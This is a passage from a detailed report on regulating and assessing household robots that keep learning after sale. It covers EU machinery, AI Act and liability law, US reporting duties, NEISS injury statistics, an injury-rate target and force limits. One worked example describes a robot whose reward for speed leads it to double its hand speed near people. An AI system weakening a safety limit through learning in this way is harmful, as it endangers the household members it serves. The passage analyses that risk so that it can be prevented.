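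A robot with a 48-volt battery falls outside the Low Voltage Directive, which starts at 75 volts for direct current. But the Radio Equipment Directive has no minimum voltage and covers anything with Wi-Fi, so a robot that sends data to its maker almost certainly meets this half of the test. The other half is whether the robot is a "household appliance", a term the Regulation does not define. In its guide to the 2006 directive, which had a similar exclusion, the European Commission interpreted the term as equipment for housekeeping, such as washing, cleaning and cooking, and did not count garden machines. That is why robot vacuum cleaners come under electrical law and robot mowers under machinery law. Clearing a table is housekeeping, so a maker could plausibly argue that the example robot is a household appliance.

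Current practice, however, suggests that the Machinery Regulation covers household robots. The law firm SKW Schwarz writes that humanoid robots generally count as machinery, and Compliance Gate's *List of Products covered by the Machinery Regulation* includes service robots, with ISO 13482 among their standards. The purpose of the exclusion for household appliances is a better argument for covering these robots. Legislators excluded the appliances because other laws already dealt with them, but those laws treat mechanical danger only in general terms and don't address a robot arm that changes its behaviour near a toddler.

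The robot therefore more likely counts as machinery, although the wording is open to dispute. Preparing for the Machinery Regulation is safer, because a maker that wrongly relies on the exclusion will have sold robots without a valid declaration, and authorities can order them off the market. If the regulation turns out not to apply, the maker has only done some unnecessary paperwork.

### What the Machinery Regulation requires of a robot that learns

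*Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework* (Mahler, 2024) counts systems with "self-evolving behaviour" among the Regulation's central features. The Regulation does not define the term but contrasts it with software "incapable of learning or evolving", so a policy that changes in the home clearly qualifies.

Before selling such a robot, the maker has to include in its risk assessment the hazards it can foresee from the ways the robot's behaviour is intended to change. For the example robot, this means assessing the grips, paths and speeds that practice might produce, as well as those of the policy it is sold with. The practical way to do this, as under ISO 13482, is to set limits on the robot's behaviour and assess the worst behaviour they allow.

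The rules on control systems also forbid a self-evolving system from making the machine act beyond its "defined task and movement space". The maker sets the limits of the safety functions in the risk assessment. Neither the robot nor its operator may then change settings or rules in a way that could lead to a hazardous situation. This expressly applies to the learning phase too. It must also be possible to correct the robot at all times. Keeping the speed limit in memory that learning cannot change is therefore close to a legal requirement.

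Another rule requires "particular attention" to several points, including that no piece held by the machine shall fall. This is hard to meet for a robot that practises with glasses, because it will sometimes drop one while trying an unfamiliar grip. The Regulation makes some allowance where the state of the art does not let a maker fully meet a requirement, but a maker would struggle to rely on that if it planned for broken glass when it could have used plastic beakers.

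The Regulation also protects domestic animals and property "where appropriate", so it can still cover the cat and the glassware even if the next edition of ISO 13482 leaves them out.

Finally, the robot's log of interventions and safety-software versions must cover the five years after each upload, and data on the decisions of software-based safety systems must be kept for one year. The robot must also collect evidence of any modification to its installed software, but the text sets no retention period for this evidence. The requirements should therefore also include a lasting record of the ordinary policy version.

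### When an outside body has to check the robot

Makers may assess most machines themselves, but the European Parliament and Council require them to use a notified body for machine-learning systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that ensure safety functions. A notified body is an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products. Depending on the procedure, it examines the design, audits the maker's quality system or checks each unit.

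The European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026) state that this assessment covers only the embedded learning system, not the complete machine. If the example robot's policy learns every night but a conventional limiter controls the robot's speed, the maker can still do its own assessment of the whole robot. If the maker relies on the policy to slow the robot near people, the policy performs a safety function and a notified body has to assess it. A design certificate lasts up to five years, and the maker has to tell the notified body about changes that may affect conformity, an arrangement poorly suited to a network that changes every night.

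A frozen neural network that detects children is harder to classify. On a literal reading, its behaviour is not self-evolving. But the legislators' reasons for requiring outside assessment include data dependency and opacity, which also apply to a frozen network. The legislators also describe the exempt software as "programmed only to execute certain automated functions", which fits a neural network poorly. If a supplier sells the detector as a separate component, it may assess it by itself, as a device for detecting people, only by following harmonised standards (those the EU has formally recognised) that cover all the relevant requirements.

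The Commission's new guide should settle the matter, but its editors have not yet agreed on the text about AI safety functions. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the Commission's expert group approved four chapters for provisional publication on 5 November 2026. The chapter on control systems explains protection against interference and the version log but omits the rule on the learning phase. A maker that plans to sell in early 2027 should ask a notified body about the matter now.

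### When learning counts as a substantial modification

A *substantial modification* is a change after sale that can turn whoever makes it into the legal manufacturer. Under the Machinery Regulation, the change may be physical or digital, and it has to meet all of these conditions:

- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
- It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
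- It calls for guards or protective devices that require a change to the existing safety control system, or for extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong.

Whoever makes such a modification takes on the manufacturer's duties, including a new conformity assessment. Private owners who modify their own robot for their own use are exempt, so a parent who teaches the robot a new chore does not take on these duties. A care home that teaches its robot a new chore might, and so might a company that sells extra skills for other makers' robots.

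Ordinary learning usually doesn't meet the first condition, because a maker that sells a learning robot has planned for it to learn. The maker then has to cover that learning in its original risk assessment. Unforeseen learning is a less clear case. The Regulation refers to a natural or legal person who carries out the modification, and a robot is neither, so the maker could argue that nobody modified the robot. This argument wouldn't help much, because the maker designed the learning and chose the reward, and a robot that has learned something hazardous probably no longer meets the requirements anyway. An unplanned update to a whole fleet is a simpler case, because the maker clearly carried it out.

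A maker could abuse the word "foreseen" by writing that "the robot's behaviour may change" and claiming to have foreseen everything. An assessor should accept a risk assessment only if it names the behaviour that may change and the bounds it must stay within. The Regulation leaves the technical question of how to approve each new policy within those bounds largely to the maker.

### The AI Act after its 2026 amendments

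The EU's AI Act (2024/1689) imposes its heaviest duties on AI systems it classes as high-risk. AI that is a product, or a safety component of one, falls into this class if the law covering that product requires a third-party assessment. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) changed the definition of a safety component and the timetable. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the Omnibus was published on 24 July as Regulation 2026/1744 and entered into force three days later.

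AI used solely for non-safety aspects of convenience, automation or performance is no longer a safety component, but an AI system does count as one, whatever its purpose, if its failure would endanger health and safety. A table-clearing policy exists for convenience, but the maker has a good argument that it is not a safety component only if a separate limiter keeps the arm harmless whatever the policy does.

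The amendments also moved machinery to a different part of the Act. KAN, the German commission that represents occupational safety in standardisation, describes this change in *Digital Omnibus on AI* as a late proposal that long remained contentious. The European Commission must now add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that are equivalent to the Act's high-risk requirements, which will not apply to machinery directly. The new requirements must apply by 2 August 2028 and reflect the Act's rules on risk management, data, human oversight, accuracy, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. For about eighteen months from January 2027, the Machinery Regulation's own provisions on learning will apply without these additions.

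The list of rules to carry over omits a useful clause from the AI Act. Under that clause, changes to a high-risk system that continues to learn do not count as a substantial modification if the provider had already determined them at the first assessment and documented them. Robot makers will have to rely instead on the Machinery Regulation's looser phrase "foreseen or planned".

The amendments also make the household-appliance exclusion matter more. The AI Act still applies directly to radio equipment, but a third-party assessment that concerns only radio spectrum or interference no longer makes a product's AI high-risk. A robot excluded from the Machinery Regulation as a household appliance would probably fall outside the high-risk rules too, and its learned child detector might be sold without any outside check.

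Makers may want to test a learning robot in real homes before selling it. The European Parliament and Council now let member states permit real-world tests of high-risk AI in machinery, under national frameworks with safeguards. A maker would need to check whether its country has adopted such a framework.

### Reporting and recalls in the EU

Under the Machinery Regulation, a maker that has reason to believe its machine does not conform must immediately correct it, withdraw it from sale or recall it. If the machine also presents a risk, the maker must inform the authorities in every member state where it sold the machine. A recall aims to get the product back from the user. Restoring an earlier policy over the internet is a milder correction, and it is enough only if the earlier policy is safe.

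The EU's General Product Safety Regulation (2023/988), which has applied since December 2024, covers consumer risks that more specific EU laws do not. It lists a product's "evolving, learning and predictive functionalities" among the aspects to consider when assessing safety. Its rules on accidents and recalls also apply to products covered by other EU laws. If a robot causes a death or serious injury, the maker must notify the authorities through an online portal without undue delay. In a recall, the maker must normally offer owners a choice between at least two of repair, replacement and refund.

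### Who pays for learned behaviour in the EU

The new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, while robots placed on the market earlier stay under the 1985 directive. An injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that the maker was careless. When deciding whether a product is defective, a court must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale. According to the preamble, a maker who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes.

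Under the 1985 directive, a maker could avoid liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. This is nearly always true of defects in learned behaviour. The new directive removes this defence if the defect comes from software or updates within the maker's control, or from the lack of a safety update. It is less clear what happens when a policy changes on the robot without an update from the maker, but the defence will probably fail there too, because the maker supplied the learning software and can usually replace the policy or switch learning off. National courts have yet to confirm this.

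A maker can still argue that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless the member state has abolished that defence. The defence would be weak if the robot caused harm while exploring, since engineers have studied that danger for years.

Evidence matters more than before. A court can order the maker to disclose its evidence, and will presume a defect if the maker refuses. It will also presume a defect if the robot breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. If the maker let learning alter a safety limit, the family would therefore have much less to prove. The family can sue up to ten years after sale, and a substantial modification through continuous learning restarts that period. A maker that keeps decision data for only one year satisfies the Machinery Regulation but may lack the evidence it needs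 to defend a later claim.

Compensation covers damage to private property, without the old directive's €500 threshold. In principle, an owner could claim for a single broken wine glass, though few will sue over such a small loss.

### The United States

Under the Consumer Product Safety Act of 1972, most products need no government approval before sale. The Consumer Product Safety Commission can set mandatory rules for particular products, but it has none for household robots. A learning robot can therefore go on sale, and change afterwards, without the Commission examining it.

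The main duty is to report hazards to the Commission. A maker, importer, distributor or retailer must do this if it obtains information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a product has a defect that could create a substantial hazard, or poses an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. The duty applies even if nobody has been hurt. The company has 24 hours to report, after an investigation that should normally take no more than ten working days. Fleet learning makes the duty arise sooner, because a company that receives data from every robot can hardly claim that it couldn't have known about a problem.

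The Act does not define when learned behaviour is a defect. The Commission considers the pattern of the defect, the number of products and the severity of the risk. If one robot in ten thousand learns an unsafe behaviour, the company might call it an isolated fault, but if the same reward produces that behaviour in many homes, the learning method itself looks defective. A company that knowingly fails to report faces a civil penalty, capped since 2022 at $17.15 million for a related series of violations. Most recalls are voluntary agreements, and the Commission generally has to hold a hearing before it can impose one.

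The Commission entered 2026 with only one member, Peter Feldman. President Trump had removed three of its five members in May 2025, and another left that August. One member is too few for the quorum set by statute, which could give a maker grounds to contest a compulsory recall. The administration had also proposed moving the Commission's work into the health department. The duty to report still applies.

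State law governs compensation. Courts usually ask whether the product was defective when it left the seller, so a family would probably argue that the learning method lacked a necessary limit from the start. In many states, the maker also has a duty to warn customers about dangers it discovers later. Courts have rarely had to apply either rule to a robot that changed its own policy.

### The United Kingdom and China

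The UK is not bound by the new EU liability directive. The law firm Osborne Clarke notes that the UK's Consumer Protection Act 1987 does not address AI or software, and that the Law Commission is reviewing product liability. Great Britain's machinery rules come from the old EU machinery directive and have no provisions on self-evolving behaviour. A maker that sells in both markets will therefore, in practice, design to meet the EU rules.

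In early 2026, China published a standard system for humanoid robots and embodied intelligence, a plan for the standards the industry needs, from components to applications, including safety and ethics. The plan does not itself require makers to reassess a robot that has learned something new. Duties to recall dangerous products come from China's general product law.

### An update that makes the robot faster near people

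Suppose the maker sells the example robot in February 2027 with a policy that slows the hand to 0.4 m/s when a person is within reach. The reward counts glasses delivered per hour. After three months of practice in the flat, the hand moves at 0.8 m/s near people. With an effective mass of 10 kg, its kinetic energy has risen from 0.8 to 3.2 joules. The separate limiter, set to 1 m/s, has never activated, and nobody has been hurt.

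In the EU, the maker's duties depend on its original risk assessment. If the maker showed that contact at 1 m/s is acceptable for everyone in the flat, including the two-year-old, the change lies within the planned evolution and needs no new legal assessment. If the assessment relied on the hand slowing to 0.4 m/s, the policy performed a safety function, and a notified body should have assessed it before sale. Learning has also weakened that function, which the Regulation forbids. The maker has to correct the robot at once and inform the authorities. If the correction adds a fixed limit and a sensor that detects people, the maker also has to assess the new design.

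The owner has none of these legal duties, even after telling the robot to work faster. If the maker copies the faster policy to its whole fleet, every robot that relied on the slower speed has the same fault.

In the US, no federal rule requires a new assessment. The maker has to decide whether the higher speed is a defect that could create a substantial hazard. If the evidence reasonably supports that conclusion, the maker has 24 hours to report it. A doubling of speed at the height of a toddler's face is a strong reason to report before anyone is injured.

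| Duty | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Reassess | The maker, if the new speed lies outside its risk assessment; a notified body too, if a learning system performs a safety function | Nobody, under federal product-safety law |
| Report | The maker, if the robot does not conform and presents a risk; also after a death or serious injury | Maker, importer, distributor and retailer, within 24 hours of having reportable information |
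| Correct or recall | The maker, immediately | The maker, usually under a voluntary agreement |
| Pay for an injury | The maker, without proof of carelessness; the importer as well if the maker is outside the EU | Usually the maker, if the family proves its case under state law |

Both columns depend on somebody noticing the change. The limiter did not act and the robot cleared the table faster, so the owner had no reason to complain. Only a record of the robot's hand speed near people would have revealed the problem before an accident, and the maker has to decide before the sale to keep one.

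## Using household injury data to find hazards and set a target

A maker has no accident records of its own before it sells its first robot, but hospitals have decades of records of how people get hurt at home by knives, glass, shelves and machines. An assessor can use these records to list hazards and to decide how rare injuries from the robot must be.

### From one hospital visit to a national estimate

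The most useful records come from the National Electronic Injury Surveillance System (NEISS), which the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) has run for more than 45 years. CPSC's *National Electronic Injury Surveillance System (NEISS)* explains that the agency estimates national totals from emergency-department visits involving consumer products at a sample of hospitals.

Any US hospital with an emergency department and at least six beds can be in the sample. CPSC groups the hospitals by location and emergency department size, with a separate group for children's hospitals. The sampled hospitals supply new cases every night. A record gives the patient's age and sex, the diagnosis, the injured body part, codes for up to three products, and a narrative of up to 400 characters describing what happened.

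Each case has a statistical weight $w_i$, roughly the number of similar cases nationwide that it stands for. The national estimate is the sum of the weights, and its uncertainty comes from the coefficient of variation (CV), which is the standard error divided by the estimate:

$$\hat N=\sum_i w_i, \qquad \text{95\% interval}=\hat N\,(1\pm 1.96\times \mathrm{CV})$$

In 2024, for example, the sampled hospitals recorded 840 injuries involving glass bottles or jars. Their weights add up to an estimated 35,248 injuries nationwide, so each recorded case represents about 42 on average. The coefficient of variation is 0.10, which gives a 95% interval from about 28,300 to 42,200.

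CPSC considers an estimate unstable if it is below 1,200, rests on fewer than 20 cases, or has a coefficient of variation above 33%. Its online query tool withholds such estimates. Estimates for new kinds of machine easily fail these tests. *Recreational Drone-Related Injuries in Children* (Khan and Brown, 2021) found only 26 injured children in NEISS data from 2010 to 2019. Most of the injuries (15 of 26) were to the head and face, but with fewer than three cases a year, the data could not show whether the danger was growing.

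The codes record which products were involved in an injury, but the National Safety Council's *Consumer Product Injuries* cautions that those products may not have caused it. If a toddler trips on a rug and hits a table, the injury can count under both rugs and tables, so adding up the totals for different products can count the same injury more than once.

Analysts can use the narratives to find cases involving anything that has no code of its own. CPSC gives the example of someone hurt while eating on a bicycle. There is a code for bicycles but none for eating, so an analyst has to download the year's cases and search the bicycle narratives. Analysts can find robot vacuum cases the same way, by searching the vacuum-cleaner narratives for "robot" and for brand names, but they will miss every case in which the hospital's note just says "vacuum".

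### NEISS in 2026, and its European counterpart

The sample is getting smaller. According to CPSC, the 2024 estimates come from 77 of the 100 selected hospitals. In July 2026, CPSC (2026) described the sample as roughly 70 of the country's more than 5,000 emergency departments, with none in 14 states. It plans to replace the system by the beginning of 2027 with NEISS-Remodel, or NEISS-R, which will use electronic health records from all 50 states. The agency expects the new system to detect rare and fast-growing hazards much sooner, which would be useful for a product like a home robot.

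Hospitals have been reluctant to join. *Trump Administration Demands Hospitals Share Emergency Room Records* (Seitz, Rosenfeld and Tahir, 2026) reports that CPSC asked for identifiable records of all emergency patients, including those whose injuries had nothing to do with a product. The agency wanted at least 100 hospitals to start sending records by the end of 2026, and its contractor told hospitals they had to take part. In August, *Trump administration softens demand for hospitals to share emergency room medical records* (Robles, 2026) reported that the agency was now telling hospitals that participation was voluntary. In September, Senator Markey's office (2026) published a letter urging the agency to suspend the project.

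Figures from 2027 onwards may not be comparable with earlier ones, because the hospitals and the method of collection will both change. Trends in the existing data already need careful interpretation. The National Safety Council reports that product-related injuries rose by 0.6% in 2023 and by 18.2% in 2024, but some of the 2024 jump may reflect which hospitals reported. An assessor should therefore base the target on a full year of data from the old system, and recalculate it once the new system has a full year of data.

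The nearest European equivalent is the European Injury Data Base, which collects emergency-department records from hospitals in participating countries. Its basic data set covers matters such as where the injury happened and what the person was doing, and only the full data set also identifies the product and includes a narrative. Participation is voluntary and varies from country to country, so the data are better for checking how a type of accident happens than for calculating a rate. The EU's Safety Gate system publishes alerts about products that authorities have found dangerous, but it does not count injuries.

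### Machines that resemble the robot, and things it would handle

An assessor who looks for a home robot in the injury data will probably begin with machines that resemble it. These are the 2024 estimates for two such groups:

| Product group | All ages | Under 5 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawn mowers | 93,027 | 748 | 36,995 |
| Toys of all kinds | 212,491 | 87,156 | 10,530 |

The figure of 748 is below CPSC's threshold of 1,200, so it shows only that mower injuries to small children are rare. CPSC's annual highlights have no separate line for vacuum cleaners or powered toys. An assessor who needs those figures has to query the individual product codes, and the result for vacuum cleaners will mix robots with ordinary upright models.

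The other place to look for hazards is among the objects the robot would pick up, bump into or knock over. The figures for knives come from CPSC's ranking of the top 20 product groups in each age band. Knives are not in the top 20 for every band, so the figures in two of the columns are only bounds.

| Product group | All ages | Under 5 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knives and other unpowered cutlery | 410,280 | at most 17,600 | 29,800 to 50,800 |
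| Small kitchen appliances | 71,972 | 2,716 | 13,510 |
| Glass bottles and jars | 35,248 | 2,157 | 3,931 |
| Tables | 362,844 | 92,981 | 123,547 |
| Desks, cabinets, shelves and racks | 299,732 | 38,542 | 105,804 |
| Television sets and stands | 42,512 | 6,467 | 12,280 |

Drinking glasses and kettles need their own queries. Scalds are harder to find because a hospital might record a spilled cup of tea under the cup, the kettle or the table it fell from. The analyst therefore has to search the narratives for "tea" and "coffee".

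Knives alone account for more injuries than mowers and toys together, though this doesn't prove much by itself, since people use knives every day and mow perhaps once a week. The way the injuries happen is a better reason to concentrate on the second table. About 16% of people with mower injuries were admitted to hospital or were dead on arrival, compared with 6% for glass bottles, but a mower is dangerous mainly because of its blade, and the example robot has none. Many toy injuries come from children swallowing small parts or riding on toys. A slow arm on a wheeled base has few of these hazards, but it takes on the hazards of whatever it holds, and at 60 objects a day it will pick up nearly 22,000 things a year.

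Most of the people counted in the furniture figures probably fell against a table or walked into a shelf, and a robot that clears dishes does not make that much more likely. But it could pull or push furniture over. CPSC estimates that tip-overs of furniture and televisions led to 17,800 emergency visits a year between 2020 and 2022. About 82% of these involved furniture, equal to around 1% of all the injuries recorded under chairs, tables and storage furniture in 2024. But reported tip-overs killed 217 people between 2013 and July 2023, and 55% of them were children between one and three years old.

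A simple physical measure, anchoring furniture to the wall, seems to have reduced tip-over injuries and deaths. CPSC (2025) credits its anchoring campaign with contributing to a decline of nearly 50% over ten years. The maker of the example robot could make anchored shelves and televisions a condition of installation, which would protect the toddler from its mistakes whatever policy the robot is running.

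### What is on record about robots

There is little data on accidents with robots in private homes. In the best-known robot vacuum accident, in South Korea in 2015, the machine sucked in the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor, and emergency services had to free her. The designers presumably did not expect a person to be lying level with the suction inlet, though sleeping on the floor is common in South Korea.

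Injuries from robotic mowers are better documented because researchers have staged collisions instead of relying on accident reports. In 2021, Sophie Lund Rasmussen and colleagues published tests in which they ran 18 models of robotic mower into dead hedgehogs and graded the damage. With one exception, the mowers had to touch a hedgehog to detect it, and none detected the smallest ones, dependent young weighing less than 200 grams. The damage ranged from none to severe wounds, depending on the mower. Damage was lower with blades that pivot on impact, a skid plate under the blades, and front-wheel drive. Taller hedgehogs were also damaged less than shorter ones.

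Dead animals are unsuitable for routine product tests, so the researchers then developed hedgehog dummies. They also drove a disarmed mower towards live hedgehogs to see how they would react. Some ran away and others stayed put, so manufacturers cannot rely on the animals to escape.

A household robot's assessor can copy this approach by testing the robot with dummies the size of an adult's shin, a cat's tail and a toddler's fingers, since a sensor that works well for the shin may miss the tail or fingers. The mower results also support limiting the consequences of errors, because the pivoting blade and the skid plate reduced the damage even when the mower had not detected anything.

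The accidents with humanoids happened at public shows. On 1 June 2026, a humanoid robot performing martial-arts moves at a scenic spot in Xinjiang, China, kicked a boy in the abdomen. According to *Incident 1536* in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of press reports, the robot was probably a Unitree G1 and was performing near children without clear barriers. The boy's mother said he was not seriously hurt, and the cause of the kick is unknown. TVB News' *China robot attack on a boy mid-show* (2026) adds that his parents went to the police and that some commentators called for buffer zones at such shows.

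It was one of at least three such cases in China in 2026. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, runs a monitor of AI incidents. AI writes the monitor's summaries from press articles, so the details need checking. OECD's *Humanoid Robot Injures Child During Dance Performance in Shaanxi* (2026) describes a robot dancing in a shopping mall in March that hit a child in the face with its arm and continued its routine because it had not detected the child. The worst case was in August, when a Unitree humanoid at a science museum in Hubei kicked a five-year-old girl in the face and she lost four teeth, according to OECD's *Child Injured by Humanoid Robot During Demonstration in China* (2026).

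These accounts show how a robot's moving limb can hit a child's face when nothing keeps the two apart. The example flat has no barriers either. Its robot moves far more slowly than the robots in martial-arts displays, so an injury would be milder, but the toddler will be near it every day. None of these accounts describes a robot that was learning at the time, and we can't use them to estimate an injury rate because nobody has counted the shows without injuries.

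The same database lists two older cases that are closer to household hazards. In July 2016 a security robot rolled over a child in a shopping mall, and that November a robot at a Chinese technology fair smashed a glass booth and injured a visitor. The second is the only one of these cases in which the robot hurt someone through an object, and it is probably the most relevant to a robot that handles glass.

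### What the data leave out

NEISS includes only injuries treated in emergency departments. Many people with a cut finger see a family doctor or put on a plaster instead. CPSC estimates the number of injuries treated in other medical settings with a statistical model, which uses ratios of other medical visits to emergency visits that vary by the patient's age and sex, the diagnosis and the body part (CPSC's *Death and Injury Report 2024* describes the method). Neither NEISS nor the model covers injuries that people treat at home.

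Household injury data don't include near misses. If the robot drops a glass half a metre from the toddler, hospitals don't record it, though such events are much more frequent than injuries and would give earlier warning. The data also leave out injured animals and broken possessions, so there is no national figure to compare with how often the robot hurts the cat or breaks a wine glass. For these, the requirements have to set limits without a benchmark, for instance a maximum number of broken glasses a month that the owner has agreed to.

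The data also omit hours of use, so they can't be used to compare injury rates between a machine that runs all day and a tool that someone uses for a minute. For example, NEISS reports 93,027 mower injuries but not how many hours people spent mowing.

There is also no field for whether a product was autonomous, which software version it was running, or whether it was learning. An investigator could ask, but follow-up investigations make up less than 1% of cases, according to Senator Markey's office, which cites the agency's coding manual. Under the manual, hospitals should not report visits associated with medical devices, so injuries caused by a similar robot sold as a medical device for disabled people might never appear in the data.

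A robot maker can close most of these gaps because its robots can record data that hospitals can't. An assessor should require each robot to log its operating hours, dropped objects, unexpected contacts and protective stops, along with the policy version and whether the robot was exploring at the time. The maker still depends on owners to report injuries that the robot doesn't detect.

### Whether old injuries can predict a new machine

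A sceptic could object that injury statistics about people and kitchen knives may have no bearing on how a learning robot will fail, since nobody has lived with a robot that practises handling glassware. The history of drones gives this objection some support, because the early data were too sparse to show much. Learning robots are also harder to predict because their behaviour next year may differ from their behaviour now.

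The objection is right that human injury rates don't show how often a robot will cause injuries. How often people cut themselves on glass depends on how they handle it, and the robot will make different mistakes. Injury rates can also be low because people take precautions against a serious hazard. Children aged one to four have a lower rate of hospital visits for knife injuries than the population as a whole because parents keep knives out of reach. A robot that puts a clean knife on a low shelf removes that protection, and the low rate no longer applies. It would therefore be a serious mistake to cross knives off the list of hazards because few toddlers are hurt by them.

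But the objection has much less force against using injury data to identify kinds of harm and their severity. Broken glass cuts a foot the same way whether a person or a robot dropped it, and a falling television is equally heavy. The humanoid accidents happened with a new kind of machine, yet anyone could have foreseen that a hard limb swinging near a child might hit the child's face. It is therefore reasonable to use injury data to find hazards, judge how bad they are, and learn how much harm households put up with now. Only tests and the robot's own records can show how often it will hurt someone.

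The search gives the following list for the example robot. The list is a starting point for a hazard analysis and is certainly incomplete. The last hazard has no injury figures, so an analyst who relied on NEISS alone would have left it out.

| Hazard | Evidence | Most at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Broken glass on the floor or table | Injuries from glass bottles and jars; the smashed booth of 2016 | Toddler |
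| Knife or glass left within reach | Knife injuries; the low figure for toddlers depends on adult care | Toddler |
| Arm strikes the face | The humanoid accidents in Shaanxi and Hubei | Toddler |
| Shelf or television pulled over | Tip-over injuries and deaths | Toddler, older visitors |
| Hot drink spilled | Needs a search of the narratives | Toddler |
| Person trips over the base | Falls are the largest group of home injuries | Older visitors |
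| Wheels or arm injure an animal that the sensors miss | Hedgehog tests | Cat |

### A target for the example robot

The target is an injury rate that the robot must stay below. One way to choose it is to find out how often people get hurt doing the same work. Glass bottles and jars are a reasonable stand-in for dining-table glassware, although an assessor should repeat the calculation with the code for drinking glasses.

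To turn the count into a rate, the assessor has to assume how much people handle these objects. Suppose that each of about 130 million US households handles glass bottles and jars for ten minutes a day. That makes 7.9 billion hours a year, and the rate is

$$\frac{35{,}248\ \text{injuries}}{7{,}900\ \text{million hours}}\approx 4.5\ \text{injuries per million hours of handling.}$$

Sampling error alone would put the rate between 3.6 and 5.3. The ten-minute figure matters more, because the rate doubles to 8.9 if the true time is five minutes and falls to 2.2 if it is twenty.

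The human rate of 4.5 injuries per million hours would be too lenient a target because the robot is slow. It takes two hours a day to do work that a person might finish in ten minutes, so the same hourly limit would allow it twelve times as many injuries for the same work. Ten thousand robots run for 7.3 million hours a year and could injure 33 people within that limit. In ten thousand ordinary households, people handling the bottles and jars themselves have about 2.7 such injuries a year.

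It is better to compare households. The 35,248 injuries equal 0.74 per million household-days, or 0.37 per million robot-hours if the robot works two hours a day. This calculation does not use the assumption about ten minutes, which was the most doubtful number. It still assumes that the robot takes over all of a household's handling of such glass, when it would take over only part and the family would continue to have accidents of its own.

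For this reason the target should be stricter than 0.37. That figure also covers only one kind of object, but the robot can hit someone, trip someone or pull over a shelf too. A target of **0.1 emergency-department injuries per million robot-hours, from all causes**, leaves some room for both problems. The size of this margin is a judgement that ISO 13482 does not settle. Someone who thinks a robot need only be as safe as the person it replaces could argue for a higher figure. The parents of a two-year-old might want a lower one because their child never agreed to the risk.

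| Step | Value |
|---|---|
| Injuries from glass bottles and jars, 2024 | 35,248 |
| Per million hours of handling, at ten minutes a day | 4.5 |
| Per million household-days | 0.74 |
| Per million robot-hours, if the robot does all the handling | 0.37 |
| Target for the example robot, all causes | 0.1 |
| Injuries a year in 10,000 robots at the target | 0.7 |

The target equals one injury in ten million hours. Performance level e, which the limit on the robot's hand speed needs to meet, caps dangerous failures at the same rate. A failed speed limiter injures somebody only if a person is in the way at that moment, so this safety function would normally account for a small part of the injuries the target allows.

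It is much harder to keep injuries from the policy's mistakes within the target. At the robot's rate of 0.3 fumbles an hour, no more than one fumble in three million may send anyone to hospital. If learning made the robot fumble a tenth as often, the limit would be one in 300,000. Most of the reduction in injuries therefore has to come from making fumbles harmless, for example by keeping the robot away from glass while the toddler is in the room.

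A maker cannot show by trial alone that its robots meet the target before sale, since that would take about 30 million robot-hours without an injury. The target is more useful for dividing the injury allowance among hazards during design and for checking the fleet's record later.

The target also has to apply to practice separately. Suppose a robot spends 1% of its hours practising and causes 5 injuries per million hours while it does so, compared with 0.05 per million during ordinary work. Its average over the year is just under 0.1, so it meets the target overall, even though its injury rate during practice is 50 times the limit. A family whose robot practises every evening after dinner, with a child still at the table, would bear most of that risk.

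## Setting limits for contact with children, pets and fragile objects

To set the speed limiter, an assessor must know how much force a body can take and convert that force into a speed. Researchers have measured tolerable forces on adults, mainly for use in factories, but they have far less data on children. For a cat or a wine glass, the maker has to work out most of the numbers itself.

### Where the adult limits come from

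Contact limits usually come from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for industrial robots that work next to people. It lists the force and pressure that a robot may apply to each part of the body. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026) reports that ISO has since absorbed it into ISO 10218-2:2025, where the method of limiting force is binding but the table of values is only informative. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli note in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) that the values did not change.

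*Collaborative robot systems* (DGUV, 2017), a guide from Germany's statutory accident insurers, explains that the pressure limits and the force limits have different origins. For the pressure limits, researchers pressed a probe against 29 points on the bodies of 100 adults until the pressure began to hurt. Each limit is the third quartile of the results, so about three quarters of the subjects felt pain at or below it. The force limits come from a review of 180 publications and are meant to stay below the mildest grade on trauma researchers' injury scale. A robot has to meet both limits, because a sharp edge can hurt with little force, and a broad, soft surface can overload deep tissue with little pressure.

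The limits also depend on whether the robot traps a body part against something, such as a wall or table (*clamping*), or the body part can recoil (*free impact*). For most of the body, the limit for free impact is twice the limit for clamping, because tissue tolerates a brief load better than a sustained one. This higher limit does not apply to the head or face.

| Body part (adult) | Force limit, clamping | Force limit, free impact | Stiffness |
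|---|---|---|---|
| Chest | 140 N | 280 N | 25 N/mm |
| Hand and fingers | 140 N | 280 N | 75 N/mm |
| Skull and forehead | 130 N | 130 N | 150 N/mm |
| Face | 65 N | 65 N | 75 N/mm |

The line between clamping and free impact is not always clear. *ISO/TS 15066* (2022), a paper on how assessors interpret the specification, describes a robot that traps someone briefly and then retreats. The contact is too short to count as clamping, which lasts more than half a second, but it is not free impact either, because the person could not recoil. In a home, it is safer to treat any contact that could trap someone as clamping.

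ISO is also drafting mechanical limits for contact with all kinds of machines, in *Safety of machinery*. The draft sorts contacts into five groups and allows 0.18 joules per square centimetre for the mildest impacts. But it covers the body only up to the shoulders, and ISO referred it back to committee in February 2026, so it does not yet provide a limit for contact with a toddler's face.

None of these limits was made for homes, and DGUV expressly excludes household robots from its guide. A manufacturer may still use them, but ISO 13482 requires it to validate that they are appropriate for its robot.

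### From a force to a speed

A limiter usually controls speed, so the maker has to work out how fast the robot's hand can move without exceeding the permitted force. Zanella and colleagues derive the formula for this speed from a simple model that treats the robot and the body part as two masses joined by a spring, which represents the soft tissue.

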